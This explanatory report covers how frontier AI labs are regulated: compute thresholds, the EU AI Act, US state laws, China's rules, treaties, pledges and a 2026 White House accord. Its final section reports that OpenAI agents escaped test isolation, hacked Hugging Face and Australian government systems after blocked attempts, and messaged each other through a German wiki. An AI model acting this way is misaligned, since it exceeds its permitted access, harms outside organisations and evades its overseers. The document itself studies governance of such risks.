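# International standards for frontier AI labs, and whether one company's leadership problems strengthen the case for them

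## What is a frontier lab, and how can international rules bind one?

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A frontier model can write prose and computer code, interpret images and operate software, and people across the world use products built on one. Very few companies can afford to train such a model. Because a serious failure or misuse could do damage far outside the country whose laws govern the lab, researchers, some governments and several of the labs have proposed international standards for all frontier labs. Disputes over how OpenAI's leaders have run their company have added another argument for such standards, which is that the world should not rely on frontier labs to govern themselves.

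Any international standard for frontier labs faces an obstacle because international law works mainly through agreements between states, and a lab is not a state.

### From training to release

To build a new model, staff first gather an immense number of examples, many from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, a program then runs the model through billions or trillions of those examples and adjusts its weights slightly whenever it makes a mistake. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them effectively has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further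 on chosen examples, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check. Developing a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Labs test their models as they develop them. The tests that matter most for regulation are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can act beyond human control or give meaningful help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a lab compares the results with thresholds set in its own safety framework. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, also run tests before release by agreement with the lab. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with partners that included both institutes.

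Employees often use a model before customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system is operational only inside the organisation that made it. Internal versions may carry fewer safeguards. Some labs give researchers "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal model may also have permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which no outside chatbot has. Companies have a strong commercial reason to deploy models internally, because a model that speeds up AI research helps to build its own successor. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose, because internal use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent studies that a public product does. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose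 About Internal Deployments?*, likewise find that these deployments face limited external oversight.

With a closed model, the lab keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, it publishes the weights for anyone to download. A lab can monitor, correct or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. According to *Leading AI companies*, a running index of industry findings from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model on a measure of cyber capabilities in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds and a rule covers only closed models, open-weight models outside the rule would reach the same capabilities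 about half a year later.

### Where the frontier begins

Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which did much to bring the term into policy, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition covers models that only might be dangerous because a developer has to take most precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses a relative test. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore lose its frontier status without changing, once a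 better one has been widely deployed for that long.

Neither definition gives a regulator a line to enforce, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded as much about theirs. Legislators have mostly turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

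A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. The European Union presumes that a model deserves special scrutiny above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York start at 10²⁶. Rijo cites a count of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above the European threshold by June 2025, and far fewer above the American one. A lab with 100,000 chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days if it got 40% of that speed in practice.

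Compute is easy to count, and a lab can forecast it before training starts, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation while the model is in use. Training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) also transfers ability with little compute. Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, which is a bigger problem in a treaty than in a statute.

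### Which companies count

A reasonable list of frontier labs for late 2026 starts with five developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover capacity used for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Lab | Seat | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | 90% range |
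|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with a US parent | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

On the same assumptions as the calculation above, OpenAI's whole fleet would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours. No lab devotes its whole fleet to one training run, but the threshold is clearly within reach for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so a government can regulate those providers as well as the labs.

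Other lists differ slightly. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* includes Amazon and Microsoft alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI. It includes no Chinese companies, though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai build models close behind those of the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so revenue is a poor guide to who is near the frontier. In mid-2025, over half of the known large-scale models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* came from the United States and a quarter from China. A rule adopted by both countries would reach almost every company named here. If neither adopted it, other governments could still set conditions for selling in their own markets, but they would have little control over what happens inside the labs.

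Each lab also has its own internal governance, the arrangements by which a company controls its leaders. In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Some labs have changed this structure. Under nonprofit control, a charity without owners can choose the company's board, so investors do not have final control. A public benefit corporation is an American form of for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, though as a rule only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI is one under nonprofit control. Internal governance also includes charters, safety committees and protection for staff who speak up. These arrangements may soon come under more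 pressure, because ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) reported in June that some of the leading companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Why a treaty stops at the state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a United Nations treaty, sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or an "accord" may also be a treaty. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, and creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. OpenAI could sign a public pledge or a contract with a government, but it could not become a party to a treaty of this kind.

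The formal reason has a practical one behind it. A company exists under national law. A state registers it, taxes it, and can search its offices and fine it, and no international body holds comparable powers over ordinary businesses. So a treaty normally obliges each state to act on the companies within its reach, and the state then makes a binding rule, meaning one the companies have a legal duty to follow.

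The largest exception is the European Union, whose members agreed by treaty to let common institutions make regulations that bind companies directly. Courts in some countries also apply certain treaty provisions without a separate statute. In both cases states consented first, and an authority with power over the company still has to enforce the rules.

### One rule, from treaty text to fine

If governments want every frontier model tested before release, the treaty article might read: "Each Party shall ensure that no company under its jurisdiction releases a frontier model before an independent body has tested it for dangerous capabilities."

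Negotiators would have to settle what those words mean, and their choices would affect what the article covers. If "frontier model" means a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a distilled model may not be covered. If "release" means giving access to outsiders, the lab may use an untested model internally for as long as it likes. As drafted, the article also requires a test without requiring the model to pass it, so a lab could find an alarming result, file it and launch the product the next day.

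Once the wording is ready, states adopt it, usually by a two-thirds vote if they are meeting at a conference. Adoption alone does not bind them to follow it. Governments then sign, which normally signals an intention to join and obliges them meanwhile not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state may attach a reservation that excludes part of the text for itself, perhaps for military models, unless the treaty forbids it or the exclusion would defeat the treaty's purpose. After domestic approval, which in the United States requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, a state ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound. The treaty takes effect on the terms it sets, often after a certain number of ratifications. This can take years. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980, whereas the 33 AI models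 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP appeared in little more than two years.

Even then the lab is free to release an untested model, because the obligation rests on its government. The legislature has to pass a statute that turns "each Party shall ensure" into "no developer shall", name a regulator, give it the power to demand test results, and set a penalty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is an example of such a statute, though it requires published safety plans and reports, not independent tests. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the group and an even smaller share for the largest. If a treaty left penalties to each legislature, the fines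 could be too small for any lab to notice.

If a lab breaks the rule and the system works, the regulator takes the lab to court and the lab pays a penalty. If the regulator does nothing, the state has broken the treaty and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Other parties can protest, start whatever dispute procedure the treaty provides or, after a serious breach, suspend their own obligations, though suspension would do little to promote testing. All of these remedies are against the state, not the lab. An outdated threshold is also hard to fix, because an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

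### Pledges, standards and laws

Most of what labs have promised so far is much less binding than a treaty. The weakest commitment is a voluntary pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British government published in May 2024. A company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. A standard is a more exact, agreed specification of what to do or measure, such as how to test for biological risk and report the result, but it binds only when a law, treaty or contract requires it. National law is stronger, with a regulator and a penalty. A treaty goes further by committing several states to keep such laws in place.

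States can also make legally non-binding promises to one another, which lawyers call soft law. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes such norms as less strictly specified and less enforceable than hard law, though they can still become widely accepted. It also notes that American policy has drifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Higher-level rules do not necessarily have more force. For a lab in San Francisco, a treaty that Congress never implements may matter less than a California statute.

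A legislature can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a statute, but the standard's force depends on the wording. California's wording on international standards is weak. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating them into its safety framework, so a lab could probably comply by explaining that it follows none. The requirements for the framework itself are stronger. The developer must write it, publish it and comply with it, and failure to comply violates the statute and carries a civil penalty. This makes a company policy that began as a voluntary document enforceable, although the company may still rewrite it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

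The same law contains a fuller version of the device for reports of serious safety incidents. The state's emergency office may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A lab may then declare that it will follow the guidance instead, and it complies with state law as long as it does. If it falls short of the guidance, it violates state law and can face a million-dollar penalty, even though the guidance alone binds nobody.

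An international testing standard could become binding in the same way. A technical committee would write it, several legislatures would cite it, and labs in all those countries would face the same requirements without a treaty. This is probably the quickest way to get common binding rules. Its weakness is that legislators leave much of the content to the committee, and the people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work for frontier labs. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted a wider range of participants to write the standards. They also doubted that voluntary certification would be enough, and discussed giving supervisors the power to punish violations, or requiring labs to get a licence before deploying a frontier model and perhaps before developing one.

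## Which rules already bind frontier labs, and where do they stop?

As of December 2026, no government requires a licence to train a frontier model. The binding rules in force mostly require labs to publish safety plans, test their models and report accidents, and most apply only once a model reaches customers. The European Union has the most power over American labs because it can order a model off the European market. California can seek a fine of up to a million dollars, while the American federal government relies on promises from the labs.

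### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) binds companies directly in all 27 member states, including foreign companies that sell there. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Providers, the companies that put models on the market, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

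The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the open-weight exemption does not apply to it. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Labs reserve chips well in advance, so they may learn this early enough that the notice is due before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. If that argument fails, the provider must test the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

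Those duties take up about a page of the Act. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused the whole code. Under the safety chapter, a lab writes a framework with risk levels, sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by its release, and in most cases brings in outside evaluators. The lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

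The Commission could not punish anyone under these provisions for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million.

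Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some lawyers think this exempts such tests. The Commission's own guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main pre-training run, which suggests the tests are covered. A recital to the Act also excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect anyone's rights. It is unclear whether this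 excludes a model that writes the code for a lab's next product. If it does, Europe's strongest powers do not reach the internal deployment that Kwon and Casper worried about.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report dangers. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is one of the few binding rules anywhere that apply to a model before customers can use it, but the state has no power to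 order a halt in response to a summary.

The incident rule is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

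*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If the intrusion injured nobody and the agent did not deceive OpenAI, California's definition of a reportable incident probably does not cover it. When an incident is reportable, the lab reports it to an office in California, and the law does not require the lab to tell the foreign government whose system its agent entered.

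New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that bar and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

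Illinois has since enacted a third law, Senate Bill 315. The three laws overlap heavily, but the existing state, federal and European instruments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. A lab may therefore have to report the same accident several times, in different terms and by different deadlines.

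The legislators who wrote the state laws don't consider them sufficient. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that third parties could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the companies because none of the three statutes lets a state set such a limit.

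### What federal law leaves out

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a wartime-style power over industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

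Seventeen months later, Trump signed an order that revived part of the idea. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes its main mechanism as a voluntary pre-release review of what the order calls covered frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, usually does the government's testing. Even if a lab agrees to a review, a bad result does not legally prevent it from releasing the model.

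Congress has put more effort into overriding state AI rules than into writing its own. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law stayed in force. The White House (2026) then asked Congress, in its National Policy Framework for AI, to override burdensome state laws.

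In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

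Khan objects to overriding state law because a ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while federal evaluation methods and accredited auditors would take years to build. If Congress passed the ban first, labs would answer to neither state rules nor federal oversight in the meantime. As a precedent, she cites a law Congress passed on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

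Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the November 2026 midterm elections have made a federal standard and tougher oversight possible.

Ordinary law still applies. A legal advocacy group has brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking statute, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the court agrees, the damages could deter labs more than a Californian fine would. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it needs a victim who can identify whose agent was responsible.

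### China

Unlike the United States and the EU, China checks generative AI services before they reach the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers such a service to people in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the regulator has registered it.

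A national technical standard shows what the regulator looks for. Testers draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is legally only a recommendation, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its registration. A government can therefore pressure companies to follow a standard without citing it in a statute.

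Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. None of the pass marks tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover training or internal use. A provider that breaks the rules risks a warning, an order to correct the problem or suspension of the service, along with penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws. The regulator can also have a foreign service blocked.

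Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added AI risk assessment and safety supervision to China's Cybersecurity Law, but only in general terms. Chinese law gives officials the firmest control over a launch, and they use it mainly to police models' public output.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty devoted to AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

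Even if it came into force, the convention would require little of frontier labs, and a state could join without much changing the rules for its labs. The convention's full obligations apply only to public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. Each state must also "address" the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it declares its choice when it joins. Negotiators accepted this arrangement after the United States and others resisted direct duties on business.

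The convention also exempts national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they need not impose one. A conference of the parties reviews each party's progress but cannot fine anyone.

### Promises before September 2026

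Frontier labs have also signed pledges. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test models inside and outside the company before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu, the Chinese lab now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework and define what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper this goes further than any statute described above, because it covers development. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

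The G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process, named after the site of its 2023 summit. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare, but it doesn't audit them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

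### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several labs disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six company leaders signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same day announced an order replacing one term with the other across the federal government. Five of the company leaders help run AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth, Jensen Huang, signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, which is not usually counted as a frontier lab. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, according to Görgen, but did not sign. No Chinese company signed.

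The text is about a page long and calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at each company. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) sets them out almost in full. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator makes the same check. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees the repairs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

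Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. The vice president that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

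Supporters thought the accord had substance. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two of the signatories were more cautious. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported, and Zuckerberg used the same words. The accord does improve on the 2023 pledges in one respect, because it names particular people inside each company, an audit team and a board committee, who can later be asked what they knew.

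Görgen criticized the deal because no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter audits, raised the same concern in *Schellman CEO*, citing a "giant loophole" in the deal and asking who audits the auditors.

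The wording supports them. The outside auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a lab decides to check its agents' network traffic once a week and does so, it passes, even though an agent could do a great deal of damage in an afternoon. The text sets no deadline, does not define a frontier model, and does not require a company to publish the audit or to delay a release because of it.

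Some outside enforcement might still be possible. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it could sue a lab that falsely advertised an independent audit. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noted that he left out the Trade Commission. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord without saying what they would be. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Creating fines for breaking a voluntary promise would take an act of Congress, not just a presidential announcement.

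### One model, from training to release

Suppose a lab in San Francisco with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell it in America and Europe.

A frontier lab that wants to train a new model needs nobody's permission to start. California already requires it to have a published safety framework, and it must notify the European Commission that the model will pass the European threshold. Halfway through training, a test shows that the model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The lab's board or chief executive can stop the run, but none of the regulators described here has a clear power to do so. The closest thing to a legal constraint is the lab's own framework. If the framework commits the lab to pausing at this point and the lab continues, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, about 26 minutes of the lab's revenue.

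After training ends, the lab's engineers use the model for three months to write code and run experiments. California's emergency office gets a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment the lab has done. The Commission may have no authority over this use, depending on how it and the courts interpret the exemption for internal use. Under the Joint Commitment, an auditor might review the lab's controls and report to the board. Again, only the lab clearly has the power to stop this, unless someone who has been harmed, or is about to be, persuades a court to order it.

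Next, the lab launches the model. CAISI may test it if the lab agrees, but cannot block the release. The lab publishes its Californian report, sends its European one, and can begin selling the same day without waiting for approval. If the Commission later concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, it can require better ones, restrict the model or have it withdrawn across the EU. US customers would keep their access. China's regulator could keep the model off the public market there altogether, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a lab like this one would probably never apply.

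| Rule | Covers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | What the enforcer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers selling in the EU; heaviest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Release, in the EU only |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
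| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing |
| US order of June 2026 | Labs that volunteer | None | None | Nothing |
| China's Interim Measures | Services for the mainland public | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Public release, in China only |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | None; the parties review one another | None | Nothing |
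| Seoul commitments and Hiroshima reporting | Companies that sign up | None | None | Nothing |
| Joint Commitment | Six American companies | Each company's own board | None | Whatever the board decides |

The European Commission's power works only while the lab still controls the model. If the lab publishes the weights on launch day, the Commission can order it to take the files down, but the order will not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

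## Why might national rules not be enough?

A government can enforce its rules only against companies, computers and sales within its reach. Supporters of international rules give three main reasons why national rules are not enough. An AI system can do harm in a country whose government has no authority over the lab that built it. A state that regulates alone may fear that its rivals will overtake it. And a lab that dislikes its government's rules might move to a country with laxer ones, or publish a model that anyone can copy across a border. A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence on all three.

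### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The company had meant to isolate their machines from the internet, but the agents got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents that were stuck on their test looked for answers elsewhere, including on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

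Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

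The Australian case started earlier but became known later. On 18 June, US time, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. After several blocked attempts, it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI later found that its agents had also breached a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

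OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing old agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, that was 54 days after the intrusion, and the company took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The Australian side was slow too. Documents tabled in parliament show that security staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and that the prime minister's office heard after nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York on 23 September. OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account.

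The incidents on American government websites were milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had made unexpected use of Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the information was public and that the company found no sign of a compromise. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude hack of an Education Department website, which failed. It saw suspicious activity on other federal and state sites but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

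OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company did not disclose this for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it did not name.

### Harm that crosses borders

Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and its officials found out about the intrusion only because OpenAI told them. Stone argues that disclosure should be a legal duty because the company holds almost all the evidence. A victim that doesn't know an agent has been inside its systems cannot investigate, sue or ask for help.

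The damage in Australia was small, but the argument is mostly about larger accidents. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if a system beyond human control threatened all of humanity, it would not matter which state's lab had built it, so every state has an interest in preventing such a system. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, think the warnings from technology leaders call for urgent international legal efforts.

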